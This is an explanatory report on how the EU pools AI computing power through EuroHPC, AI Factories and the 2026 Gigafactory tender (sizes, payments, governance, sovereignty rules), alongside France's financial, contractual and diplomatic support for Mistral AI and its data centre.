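# EU AI compute pooling and national AI champions in France and Germany

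## What are Europe's shared AI computers and its national AI champions?

The European Union and its member states are trying in two ways to secure the computing power that advanced artificial intelligence requires. States jointly pay for computers and share the right to use them, mainly through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC or EuroHPC JU). Individual governments also back companies or computing sites in their own countries. France supports Mistral AI, a Paris company that trains its own models, while Germany has put money into domestic computing sites and new laboratories.

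Both routes serve several purposes, including scientific research, the needs of small businesses, and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training these models takes very large amounts of computing power.

### Why frontier models take so many chips

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, which are set during training. The model processes text, images or other data in batches, and after each batch the training software adjusts the numbers to bring the next outputs a little closer to the target. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of additions and multiplications it takes, known as floating-point operations, or FLOP. The largest run of known size produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that this run took about 5×10^26 FLOP.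 It also estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

An H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI work in 2023 and 2024, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format. At that speed, one chip would take about 16,000 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, and 50,000 chips would take almost four months. Real runs take longer because chips operate well below their peak speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. The H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $3.4 billion, excluding the building, cables and electricity.

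The chips also have to work as one machine. Each handles part of the model or the data and exchanges results with the others before the next step, so a slow connection delays the whole run. Developers have therefore mostly put their chips on single sites with very fast internal networks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) raises the possibility that companies will split runs across several sites, because the largest single site would need nine gigawatts of power by 2030 if its growth continued, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

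Sites use different chips, so counting chips is a poor way to compare their sizes. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, so two sites with the same figure can still differ in memory or network quality, both of which matter for training.

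### Training a model and running it

Once a model has been trained, its owner can adapt it to a particular use with a much smaller amount of further training, called fine-tuning. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) treats all of these stages as needing computing power, but they need it in different forms. A large training run occupies many linked chips for weeks or months. Inference consists of millions of separate requests, which a company can spread over many smaller sites.

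A frontier developer needs chips both to develop models and to run them for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A European company with just enough chips for one final run would therefore lack the capacity to test ideas beforehand and serve customers afterwards, which accounts for much of the computing power the leaders use.

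### Two routes: pooling and champions

Compute pooling means that several states pay jointly for computing power and share access to it. The EU does this through EuroHPC, which is based in Luxembourg. Its members are the EU itself, more than thirty European countries and three private associations, and its budget for 2021–2027 is around €7 billion. The Commission's reason for pooling, given in *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, is that no European country can develop world-class supercomputing alone. EuroHPC has bought twelve supercomputers so far. JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France are Europe's first exascale machines, which can perform at least 10^18 operations a second.

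Two newer kinds of site extend this network to AI. An AI Factory is a EuroHPC supercomputer site with support services for AI users, such as training courses and help with data. There are nineteen, and the European Commission wrote in 2025 that the best-equipped had up to 25,000 advanced chips. The Council of the European Union, in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), judged that even the most advanced of them could mainly develop mid-range models. AI Gigafactories, their larger successors, do not exist yet. Each is planned as a data centre with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips at full size. A private-led consortium will build and run each one, and the EU and its states will buy compute access time, the right to use a share of the chips for a period. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes this public money as an anchor customer,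 meaning a large buyer whose advance commitment makes the data centre easier to finance.

A national champion is a company that a government favours with money, contracts, infrastructure or political support so that the country has its own supplier. The government picks the company first and then helps it obtain computers, among other things. A pooled scheme instead sets up the computers first, then allocates time on them to users from many countries under common rules.

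The shared and national approaches overlap. France and Germany pay into EuroHPC and host its machines while also supporting their own companies and sites, and a national champion can join a consortium that bids for a gigafactory. Both approaches also depend on the same foreign suppliers, including TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading-edge AI chips.

### Computers, access and developers

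Owning computers, having access to them, and training frontier models are three different things, though public debate about European AI often treats them as one. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. SpaceXAI develops models and owns huge data centres, but it rents part of that capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

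The table compares some of the largest sites with one in Portugal and a planned gigafactory. The information on owners and users comes from a dataset by Epoch AI, and the sizes of the American sites come from Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*.

| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
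| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | 32,000 (April 2026); 470,000 projected for September 2027 |
| EU AI Gigafactory (planned) | Private-led consortium | Its own customers, plus users with EU or national access time | Depends on the chips chosen (at least 75,000 of them) |

The Portuguese case matters most for Europe. Nscale is a British cloud company and the data centre is in the EU, but its listed user is Microsoft. Current plans would expand the site almost fifteenfold between April 2026 and September 2027. A large data centre in Europe adds jobs and computing capacity, but it gives European AI developers more computing power only if they rent it.

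Access to shared computers is not enough to create an independent frontier entrant, which here means a company or laboratory that trains its own models at or near the frontier and decides for itself what to train and release. Besides chips, an entrant needs researchers, data, years of funding and usually paying customers. EuroHPC owns supercomputers but is not an entrant, because it provides them for others to use. Not every national champion is an entrant either, since a government may favour a company that mainly operates data centres or one that fine-tunes models from abroad.

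The number of gigafactories is therefore a poor guide to the number of developers. The Council of the European Union defined a gigafactory as a facility able to handle very large models from development to large-scale inference. One site could host several competing training projects or a single dominant one, or it could spend most of its time running models that others had trained.

### Timeline

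- **2018.** The EU and participating countries create EuroHPC to buy and share supercomputers. The Council renews its legal basis in 2021, and an amendment in 2024 brings AI Factories into its mandate.
- **10 December 2024.** The European Commission, the EU's executive, announces the first seven AI Factories, in Spain, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg, Sweden, Germany and Greece. The EU and the host countries split the €1.5 billion cost equally, as Agence Europe reported in *EU launches first "AI Factories" to accelerate innovation and development in Europe*.
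- **11 February 2025.** At a summit in Paris, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launches InvestAI, an initiative to raise €200 billion of public and private money for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The announcement, in the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), foresees four sites of around 100,000 chips each and compares the scheme to a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva.
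- **9 April 2025.** The Commission publishes the AI Continent Action Plan. It raises the target to as many as five gigafactories and invites consortia to express interest.
- **10 October 2025.** EuroHPC selects six more AI Factories, which brings the total to nineteen, according to EuroHPC JU (2025).
- **20 January 2026.** The amended EuroHPC regulation enters into force, as EuroHPC JU (2026) announced, and gives the body legal power to support gigafactories.
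- **30 July 2026.** EuroHPC opens the tender for up to seven gigafactories. The think tank Open Future, in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), lists four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000.
- **3 December 2026.** One half of the tender closes. The other half stays open until 4 February 2027, because member states need more time to complete their budget procedures, as EuroHPC JU explains in *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

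The plan now includes more sites, but it is behind schedule. The Commission had promised the official call for the last quarter of 2025 but issued it about seven months after that quarter ended. *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the new sites should start operating by mid-2028. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have matched the world's largest when von der Leyen spoke in Paris, but it would now have about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

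### The frontier in December 2026

The strongest public models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are American. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that tested both models on Epoch AI's own research tasks. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent controls its budget and chips.

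SpaceXAI had the least computing power of the five at the end of 2025, with about 615,000 H100-equivalents. The seven planned gigafactories would hold a total of 600,000 chips at their minimum sizes. That would amount to more than 600,000 H100-equivalents, because each of the newest chips counts for more than one, but many users would share the capacity across the seven sites.

The best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are Chinese. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open-weight models at cybersecurity tasks, level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. China's example suggests that a developer can stay within months of the leaders without the world's largest data centre. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent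 of the capacity of Colossus 2. The comparison is limited because Chinese companies use many sites and cybersecurity is only one skill.

Sharing computers could leave Europe with more independent frontier AI developers than it would otherwise have, or with fewer. Cheap shared access might let a company train large models when it could never have financed a computing site itself. But joint spending might replace national money that would have sustained a second or third developer, or draw separate efforts into a single project. If European companies mainly lack capital, customers or researchers, more computers may change the number of developers very little.

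## How does the EU pool computing power, and who decides how it is used?

The EU's control over a shared computer depends on who owns it. EuroHPC owns its supercomputers and gives researchers and companies time on them. At a gigafactory, the EU and its member states will allocate only the computing time they buy, and the gigafactory's consortium will sell the rest.

### Supercomputers and AI Factories

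JUPITER is EuroHPC's most powerful supercomputer for AI work. It has computing power equivalent to about 24,000 H100 chips, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the rulebook for companies that want to build a gigafactory.

Researchers, companies and public authorities apply for computing time through access calls run by EuroHPC JU. Apart from some industrial-grade machines, the supercomputers mainly serve publicly funded research, public services, and innovation by start-ups, scale-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The nineteen AI Factories and thirteen smaller "antennas" also offer free support to start-ups and SMEs. Large companies that want months of computing time to train a commercial model are not among the main intended users.

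A state can also connect a national AI computer to the network without EU money. If the machine matches the performance of an existing EuroHPC supercomputer, EuroHPC gives it a seal and links it to the others. The state then decides whether to offer the EU any computing time on it.

### The two sizes of gigafactory

EuroHPC divides the gigafactory tender into two lots, one for medium-sized sites and one for large ones. At each site, a consortium first builds a smaller installation, then expands it to full size if the EU's next long-term budget provides the money.

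| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size, phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size, phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Power for computing equipment, phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU payment per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU payment per site, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
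| Maximum EU payment per site | €500 million | €1 billion |

The Council of the European Union wanted gigafactories to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factory, JUPITER. EuroHPC turned this into full-size minimums of 75,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. In phase 1, however, a Lot 1 site needs to be only about as large as JUPITER. The seven sites together would have at least 220,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 600,000 at full size.

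These figures measure computing capacity, although public descriptions of the scheme often present them as numbers of chips. EuroHPC counts each chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system as 7.26 H100-equivalents, so about 13,800 of these chips would be enough for a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

EuroHPC also calculates H100-equivalents differently from Epoch AI, which compares only the speed of 8-bit arithmetic. EuroHPC takes a weighted average over number formats from 4 to 32 bits and adjusts for how fast a chip can read its memory. Google's TPUv7 counts as 3.34 H100-equivalents under this method and about 2.3 under Epoch AI's. If a consortium built a site with only TPUv7 chips, 100,000 H100-equivalents by EuroHPC's count would be about 69,000 by Epoch AI's. Comparisons between the planned sites and the large American ones need to allow for this difference.

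Bids that exceed the minimums can score higher. A Lot 2 consortium that offers 70,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 200,000 at full size earns ten more points out of 100 in the final ranking than one that offers the minimum in both phases. The power requirement also leaves room for bigger sites. AMD's MI455X chip counts as 6.8 H100-equivalents and draws up to 2,500 watts, so the chips for a minimum-size Lot 2 site would need about 37 megawatts. Even with networking and storage, the site would need far less than the required 150 megawatts, though a bidder may justify a lower figure.

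A consortium may spread a gigafactory over several sites, even in different countries, but one site must reach at least 75,000 H100-equivalents. For example, a site of 75,000 in one country and one of 50,000 in another would together qualify for Lot 2. The consortium must run the sites as a single project and connect them with very fast network links.

### What the EU pays for

The EU will commit to buying computing time rather than pay for construction. The regulation also allowed an upfront contribution to the equipment. In guidance before the tender, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking planned to let each consortium choose between the two, but the final tender kept only the purchase. A consortium has up to 18 months after signing to get its phase 1 equipment working. Public payments begin only once that equipment works, and they continue for five years.

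The consortium must therefore first raise the money to build the site. It also bears the risk of delay, since the EU pays nothing for a site that is not working.

The EU may pay a site no more than 17 per cent of the site's IT investment. That investment covers the chips, storage, internal network, essential software, and the racks with their cooling and power equipment. It excludes land, the building, general utilities and running costs.

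For a Lot 2 site, the calculation works as follows:

- To draw the first €200 million, the consortium needs an IT investment of €200 million ÷ 0.17, or about €1.18 billion.
- To draw the full €1 billion, it needs €1 billion ÷ 0.17, or about €5.9 billion.

One or more states must at least match the EU's payment. If they only match it, public buyers commit at most 34 per cent of the IT investment, or €2 billion at a site with €5.9 billion of equipment. Revenue from other customers must cover the remaining €3.9 billion, the building and the running costs. States may pay more for extra computing time, but EU State aid rules apply to the excess.

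The maximum EU payment of €1 billion will probably go only to gigafactories well above the minimum size of 100,000 H100-equivalents. To receive the full amount, a consortium that built only the minimum would have to spend about €59,000 on IT per H100-equivalent. That is far more than the H100's original price of $34,000, although IT investment covers more than chips. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. Even if a consortium spent €5 billion entirely on IT, the EU could pay it no more than €850 million.

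The 34 per cent is a share of investment. The public share of the computing time may be smaller, because the price of an hour also has to cover electricity, staff, the building and the operator's profit. Suppose the EU and the states spend €400 million over five years at a Lot 2 site of 40,000 H100-equivalents. At an assumed price of €2 per H100-equivalent per hour, they would get 200 million hours, equal to about 4,600 H100-equivalents running all the time, or 11 per cent of the site. At €1 an hour, the share would be 23 per cent.

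Bidders must offer fixed prices for phase 1, and EuroHPC adjusts them for each chip's performance before comparing them. For phase 2, the price follows a formula:

new price = 0.8 × original price × change in inflation index × change in compute price index + 0.2 × original price

The inflation index combines the producer prices of electronics and energy. The compute price index tracks the cost of renting three kinds of AI chip. If the inflation index rose by 10 per cent and rental prices halved, the new price would be 0.8 × 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.2, or 64 per cent of the original. The public buyers would therefore get only part of the fall in the market price.

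### From InvestAI's €20 billion to the present scheme

In June 2025, the European Commission still intended to use InvestAI's €20 billion gigafactory fund for four or five sites, according to Euronews' *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says* (2025). It received 77 proposals covering 60 sites in 16 member states in response to its informal call for interest.

The January 2026 regulation then limited the EU's share to 17 per cent of a site's IT investment. When the tender opened in July, the Commission presented a plan for seven sites with €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment (Foo, *EU aims for seven AI gigafactories with €10 billion plan*). The €20 billion figure now refers to money the Commission hopes to attract from private investors.

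| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, phase 1 | €1 billion | Available in the current budget |
| States, phase 1 | At least €1 billion | Host states must commit it before EuroHPC can award a contract |
| EU, phase 2 | Up to €4 billion | Depends on the 2028–2034 budget |
| States, phase 2 | At least equal to the EU's payment | Indicative |
| Private investors | At least €20 billion | Expected |

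The "€30bn" in the headline of *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) combines the public and private sums. According to Stan, only about €1 billion is committed. Adding the states' matching payments for phase 1 brings this to €2 billion, roughly 7 per cent of the total.

The €30 billion also appears to assume that every site receives its maximum payment. The EU's €5 billion would be 17 per cent of about €29.4 billion of IT investment. If states contributed another €5 billion, about €19.4 billion would remain for private investors, close to the Commission's figure. Smaller sites would bring in less public and private money.

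EuroHPC's contracts will legally commit the EU only to phase 1. To release the other €4 billion, EU institutions must agree the next seven-year budget and its funding programmes, set up a successor to EuroHPC and approve the spending. Each consortium must also have met its targets. Bidders must submit a binding plan for reaching full size, but the twelve months allowed for the expansion start only once the money is available. The seven sites could therefore remain at their phase 1 size for some time, or permanently.

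InvestAI still plays a smaller role in the scheme. Bidders' plans for closing a funding gap may include expected support from its financing facility and from the European Investment Bank Group, the EU's public lender. So the EU could help finance a site as a lender or investor as well as a customer, but consortia would have to secure the loans or investment separately.

### What the public buyers receive

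The EU and the states will buy a package of computing and services, which EuroHPC divides into three layers:

- **Layer 1** gives expert users close control of the chips, storage and network, with software for scheduling their work. A developer with its own engineers would use this layer to train a large model.
- **Layer 2** adds ready-made programming environments and tools for training, fine-tuning and tracking models. It suits scientists and smaller AI teams that do not want to manage the machines.
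- **Layer 3** offers finished models and services, such as translation or document analysis. EuroHPC intends it mainly for public administrations and SMEs. The models may be open-source or commercial.

In the first contract with each Lot 1 site, half of the purchased time goes to layers 1 and 2 and half to layer 3. At Lot 2 sites, the split is 60 to 40. The buyers may change these shares by up to ten percentage points in the first contract and more freely later. A large part of the early public purchase will therefore pay for using existing models. This may help companies and public services adopt AI and bring revenue to developers whose models the sites offer, but it does not give developers more computing power for training.

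Even within layers 1 and 2, a training project has to share time with the site's commercial customers. When the public buyers request an undivided block of chips for a large run, the consortium must prioritise the request "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible", and both sides must agree on the arrangements.

This wording is far from a guarantee. It sets no minimum number of chips or length of time, and a consortium could reply that it has already promised the capacity to others. A developer planning a training run of several months would need firmer terms in a separate agreement.

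### Who gets the public computing time

EuroHPC's Governing Board, on which the Commission and the participating states sit, sets the conditions for using the EU's share of computing time. Users must be in a member state or in a country associated with certain EU programmes. Computing time is free for public bodies and for innovation by SMEs and scale-ups. Larger companies also get free time for research that the EU funds through those programmes. Free access for a fast-growing developer such as Mistral may therefore depend on whether EuroHPC treats it as a scale-up.

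The regulation also lets EuroHPC hold an EU-wide competition and give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier AI models. Winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. States may add some of their own computing time to these projects.

The Board must reserve some computing resources for EU-funded research and innovation projects, and it must intervene if one type of user gets far too much or too little computing time compared with demand. These rules spread the benefits widely, but they may make it harder to concentrate the EU's computing time on one or two very large training projects.

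Each state manages the computing time it buys. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking told governments that it was up to them to "manage, allocate and use" this capacity. A government could therefore give its share to a developer it favours, within the limits of State aid law. France and Germany can buy computing time together and still use it to support different companies.

The consortium controls all the computing time that the public authorities have not bought. It chooses its customers and sets their prices, subject to security checks. If public buyers take 11 or 23 per cent of a site's time, as in the example above, a developer's chances of getting access would depend mostly on what it could pay as an ordinary customer.

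### Who chooses and supervises the sites

EuroHPC's Governing Board also makes the final choice of consortia. For this decision, the Commission casts half of the votes on behalf of the EU, and the member states hold the other half. A choice needs the support of the Commission and of at least 55 per cent of the participating member states, which must together represent at least 65 per cent of the population of all participating member states. The Commission can therefore block a choice, and so can a large enough group of states.

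Member states vote on the result of the tender, although the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking wrote beforehand that they would have no role in evaluation or selection. They have no role in the scoring, which EuroHPC carries out with independent technical and financial experts. Their budgets also give them influence, since EuroHPC cannot choose a site unless the host country has committed its share. France and Germany are among the 18 member states that have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

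In the final ranking, quality counts for half of the score, scale and services for a quarter, and price for a quarter. The quality score covers the technical plan, the finances and the expected impact. One part of the impact score measures what a site would do for European autonomy and technology. It is worth at most 6 points out of 100, compared with 25 for price, so a bidder can gain more from a low price than from using more European technology. Sovereignty does count for somewhat more than those 6 points, although not enough to change this, because bids must reach a minimum score on the autonomy and technology part and the technical assessment also covers security and control.

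Every bid needs a Coordinator, a company or other legal body that leads the project and signs the contracts. It must be established in the EU and controlled by EU entities or citizens. The tender defines control broadly to include ownership, veto rights, board seats and commercial or financial ties. The Coordinator also needs real authority over the project, which should prevent a foreign company from using a small European partner as a front.

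Other members of a consortium may come from a long list of countries outside the EU, which includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the United Arab Emirates but not China. An American company could therefore own part of a gigafactory but could not be its Coordinator. Staff of the Coordinator or the site's host organisation must run the critical systems from within the EU, and the consortium may not hand core technical operations to subcontractors outside the EU.

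Bidders should also plan to be running a European-controlled software system within four years of the site's opening. European chips are optional, so a site could have European management and software but depend on American processors throughout its contract.

Each site will have a Public Governance Body, made up of representatives of the Commission and of the states that fund the site. The consortium needs this body's approval for three kinds of decision:

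- access agreements with non-EU organisations that could raise concerns about the EU's security, autonomy or strategic interests
- major changes to the site's ownership, finances or legal structure
- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose

The body can also monitor who uses the site and suggest further checks, but it does not run the data centre or choose ordinary customers. If a consortium prefers a bank's inference work to a start-up's training project, the body has no clear power to reverse that choice. Its powers protect the site against a foreign takeover or a risky customer, but do little to direct commercial capacity towards European developers.

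### The exemption for global customers

Public authorities will buy less than half of a gigafactory's capacity, so bidders have to show that other customers are interested. EuroHPC allows hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to be anchor customers alongside the public authorities.

Global anchor customers may control the capacity they rent and the services they provide with it. These services are exempt from the site's general sovereignty conditions, including the rule that data stay in the EU. For example, an American cloud company could rent a block of chips in a gigafactory and use them to sell its own services.

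Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the customers with enough demand to make such large sites profitable will probably include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It cites a Commission assessment which found that European data centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts bring a faster return on investment. A gigafactory operator would have the same incentive.

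Open Future also questions the assumption that Europe will need computing on this scale. If governments build very large sites before the demand exists, they encourage companies and researchers to choose forms of AI that use them. This objection is stronger for public services and smaller companies, which may do well with smaller models and local computers, than for frontier developers, which need large amounts of computing power.

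EuroHPC's tender includes two safeguards. First, screening covers the whole site, including capacity that a hyperscaler rents and resells, and agreements with non-EU users that raise strategic concerns need the Public Governance Body's approval. Second, a consortium that starts with a few large customers must have a plan, with dates, for serving more of Europe's AI companies and other users.

Neither safeguard reserves a fixed share of the computing power for Europeans. Screening may keep out a dangerous user, but an ordinary American cloud service would probably pass. A bid's plan for a wider customer base affects its score, but the tender's provisions on anchor customers do not cap any one anchor customer's share. Open Future's main criticism therefore holds for the commercial part of a site. That part could end up like Sines in Portugal, where a large European data centre mainly adds capacity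 for Microsoft.

There is still a case for the exemption, because some consortia might fail to raise the money without large foreign customers, and Europe would then also lose the publicly bought computing time. A contract with a hyperscaler could make a site possible, and others could use the capacity once the contract ended. European developers would benefit only if the contract ended early enough, or if the consortium used the income to expand.

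AI companies had asked for stricter rules before the tender opened. In the European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter of 2 March to EuroHPC's Governing Board and the Commission, associations from ten countries made four requests. The German association KI Bundesverband and Hub France IA are both members of the forum, which represents more than 3,000 companies. The final rules met its requests only in part:

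| Request | Final rules |
|---|---|
| Exclude consortia in which non-European hyperscalers have a dominant or controlling position | The Coordinator must be under EU control, but hyperscalers may be consortium members and anchor customers |
| Reserve capacity for European users, with priority for start-ups, SMEs and researchers | This applies broadly to the EU's own share of the time; the consortium may sell the rest worldwide |
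| Let states spread their payments over time | Payments run for five years, several states may share the cost, and phase 2 commitments can grow later |
| Relax the deadlines for using money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund | The January regulation already let states meet the deadline by transferring the money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026 |

The companies' request on capacity mattered most for independent developers, and the final rules differ from it more than from any of their other requests. The forum wanted any allocation to non-EU organisations to need prior approval and to serve a European strategic interest. EuroHPC instead opened the sites to users worldwide and requires approval only where an agreement raises concerns. Under the existing solution for the recovery fund, a government that waited for the tender's final terms had only about a month to transfer the money, because the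 tender opened on 30 July.

### Can countries keep their own models?

Countries and companies can share computers without sharing a model. The regulation and the tender's rules on eligibility, selection and control do not require a state to stop funding a national developer. Nor do they require a company to close its own training programme, merge it with another or hand over its models in return for ordinary access. Mistral and a German laboratory could train competing models at the same gigafactory.

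The closest thing to such a rule is the condition on free computing time for open frontier models. It applies only to projects that enter and win EuroHPC's competition, and a winner may still develop other models elsewhere. But it affects a developer's choice of what to release. To receive this support, a company that makes money by keeping its best model closed would have to publish a strong model and might lose sales. Otherwise, it would have to qualify for free time in another way, get time from a government or pay the consortium's commercial price.

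## What has France done to build up Mistral?

Mistral has grown mainly on private money, much of it foreign, and it trained its best model in its own data centres. The French state has played a smaller part, as a shareholder, lender, customer and promoter. It has also paid for research centres, supercomputers and industrial sites that the whole French AI sector can use.

### Founding and finances

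Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked at Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Two months later, before releasing a model, the company raised €105 million, and the amounts it raises have grown quickly since.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | About €240 million | Lightspeed (US) |
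| December 2023 | €385 million | About €1.9 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (US) |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | About €5.8 billion | General Catalyst (US) |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |
| March 2026 | €722 million loan | – | Seven banks |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | More than €21 billion | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) |

Mistral's latest share sale was the largest ever by a European technology company, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung co-led the sale with the American firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission set up this fund of roughly €5 billion so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Through the fund, the EU now supports Mistral in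 a way that doesn't involve shared computers.

Mistral named more than twenty investors in the round but not their stakes. The round raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, so its investors together bought about 14 per cent of the company. Samsung, a new shareholder, must hold less than that. ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, paid €1.3 billion for about 11 per cent in 2025. The new shares would have reduced its stake to between 9 and 10 per cent, but ASML also took part in the latest round and may hold more. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, has been a shareholder since 2023, but the size of its stake is not public.

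Mistral's revenue is small relative to its valuation. Mensch told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier, and that he expected more than $1 billion by the end of the year. By September, Mistral operated in 20 countries and had more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC.

### What the state has contributed

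The table separates the support that reached Mistral from the support open to the whole sector.

| Instrument | Reached Mistral | Open to the sector |
|---|---|---|
| Public equity | Bpifrance's shares (amount undisclosed) | Bpifrance plan to put up to €10 billion into AI by 2029 |
| Public lending | Bpifrance's part of the €722 million loan (undisclosed) | Bpifrance's ordinary loans |
| France 2030 grants | A place in one funded consortium | €360 million for nine research clusters; €40 million for shared data and tools |
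| Government and defence contracts | Agreement with the armed forces; computing purchase by Caisse des Dépôts (amounts undisclosed) | Ordinary public procurement |
| Public supercomputers | Some EuroHPC time in 2023 | €40 million extension of the Jean Zay machine; AI Factory France |
| Power and sites | Bpifrance's partnership with Mistral in the Fouju campus | 35 sites that the government selected for data centres |
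| Diplomacy | Promotion by President Macron | The Paris AI summit of February 2025 |

Nearly all the published amounts are for programmes covering the whole AI sector. There is no published figure for the support that went to Mistral itself, so outsiders cannot tell how much the company has cost French taxpayers.

Some of France's support for Mistral is clearly substantial. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) lists Bpifrance among the seven lenders behind the March loan. Another lender, La Banque Postale, belongs to the state-owned postal group. The other five are BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, HSBC, Natixis and the Japanese bank MUFG, so private lenders also judged the risk acceptable.

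The French state is also a Mistral customer. In January 2026 the Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement that gives the military and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models. In August, Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution that co-owns Bpifrance, promised to buy computing capacity from Mistral for several years. Mistral also works with SAP and the French and German governments on AI for public administration.

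Direct grants seem to have mattered much less. France 2030, the national investment plan, funded ARGIMI, a consortium in which Mistral worked with other companies, the national library and the national audiovisual archive. Most of the plan's AI money went elsewhere, including to universities. Public computing support is also spread more widely. In June 2026 AI Factory France, led by the national supercomputing agency GENCI, started a programme with Nvidia to simplify companies' access to computers and AI services. The programme is for companies in general, according to ServerNews' *Франция развивает ИИ-инфраструктуру в сотрудничестве с NVIDIA* (2026).

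Help with land and electricity has been slower to take effect. The government published its list of 35 sites in February 2025 to shorten the search for land and grid connections. Eighteen months later, the head of Iliad, the telecoms group that owns the cloud company Scaleway, complained that authorising an AI data centre in France still took two and a half years (Lellouche, 2026, *« Deux ans et demi pour autoriser un data center IA en France »*). Iliad would benefit from easier permits, but a delay that long is serious when the largest AI sites are growing so fast.

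France's diplomatic backing has cost little and has probably been worth a good deal to Mistral. According to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026), Macron made the company the standard-bearer of French innovation at home and abroad. Before the 2025 summit, he urged television viewers to download Mistral's assistant instead of ChatGPT. France also fought for the company's interests in Brussels. In late 2023, with Germany and Italy, it opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Cédric O, a Mistral shareholder and early adviser who had been France's digital minister until 2022, argued publicly for lighter rules.

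### Mistral's own computers

Mistral's main known site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, about 30 kilometres south of Paris. Mistral announced it in February 2025 with Eclairion, a French company that builds data centres for densely packed chips. The March 2026 loan pays for 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips there, which works out at about €52,000 a chip. They bring the power available for Mistral's computing equipment to 44 megawatts.

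A GB300 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so 13,800 GB300s equal about 35,000 H100s by Epoch AI's method. That would put the site between the phase 1 minimums for a medium and a large gigafactory. It has roughly 2 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

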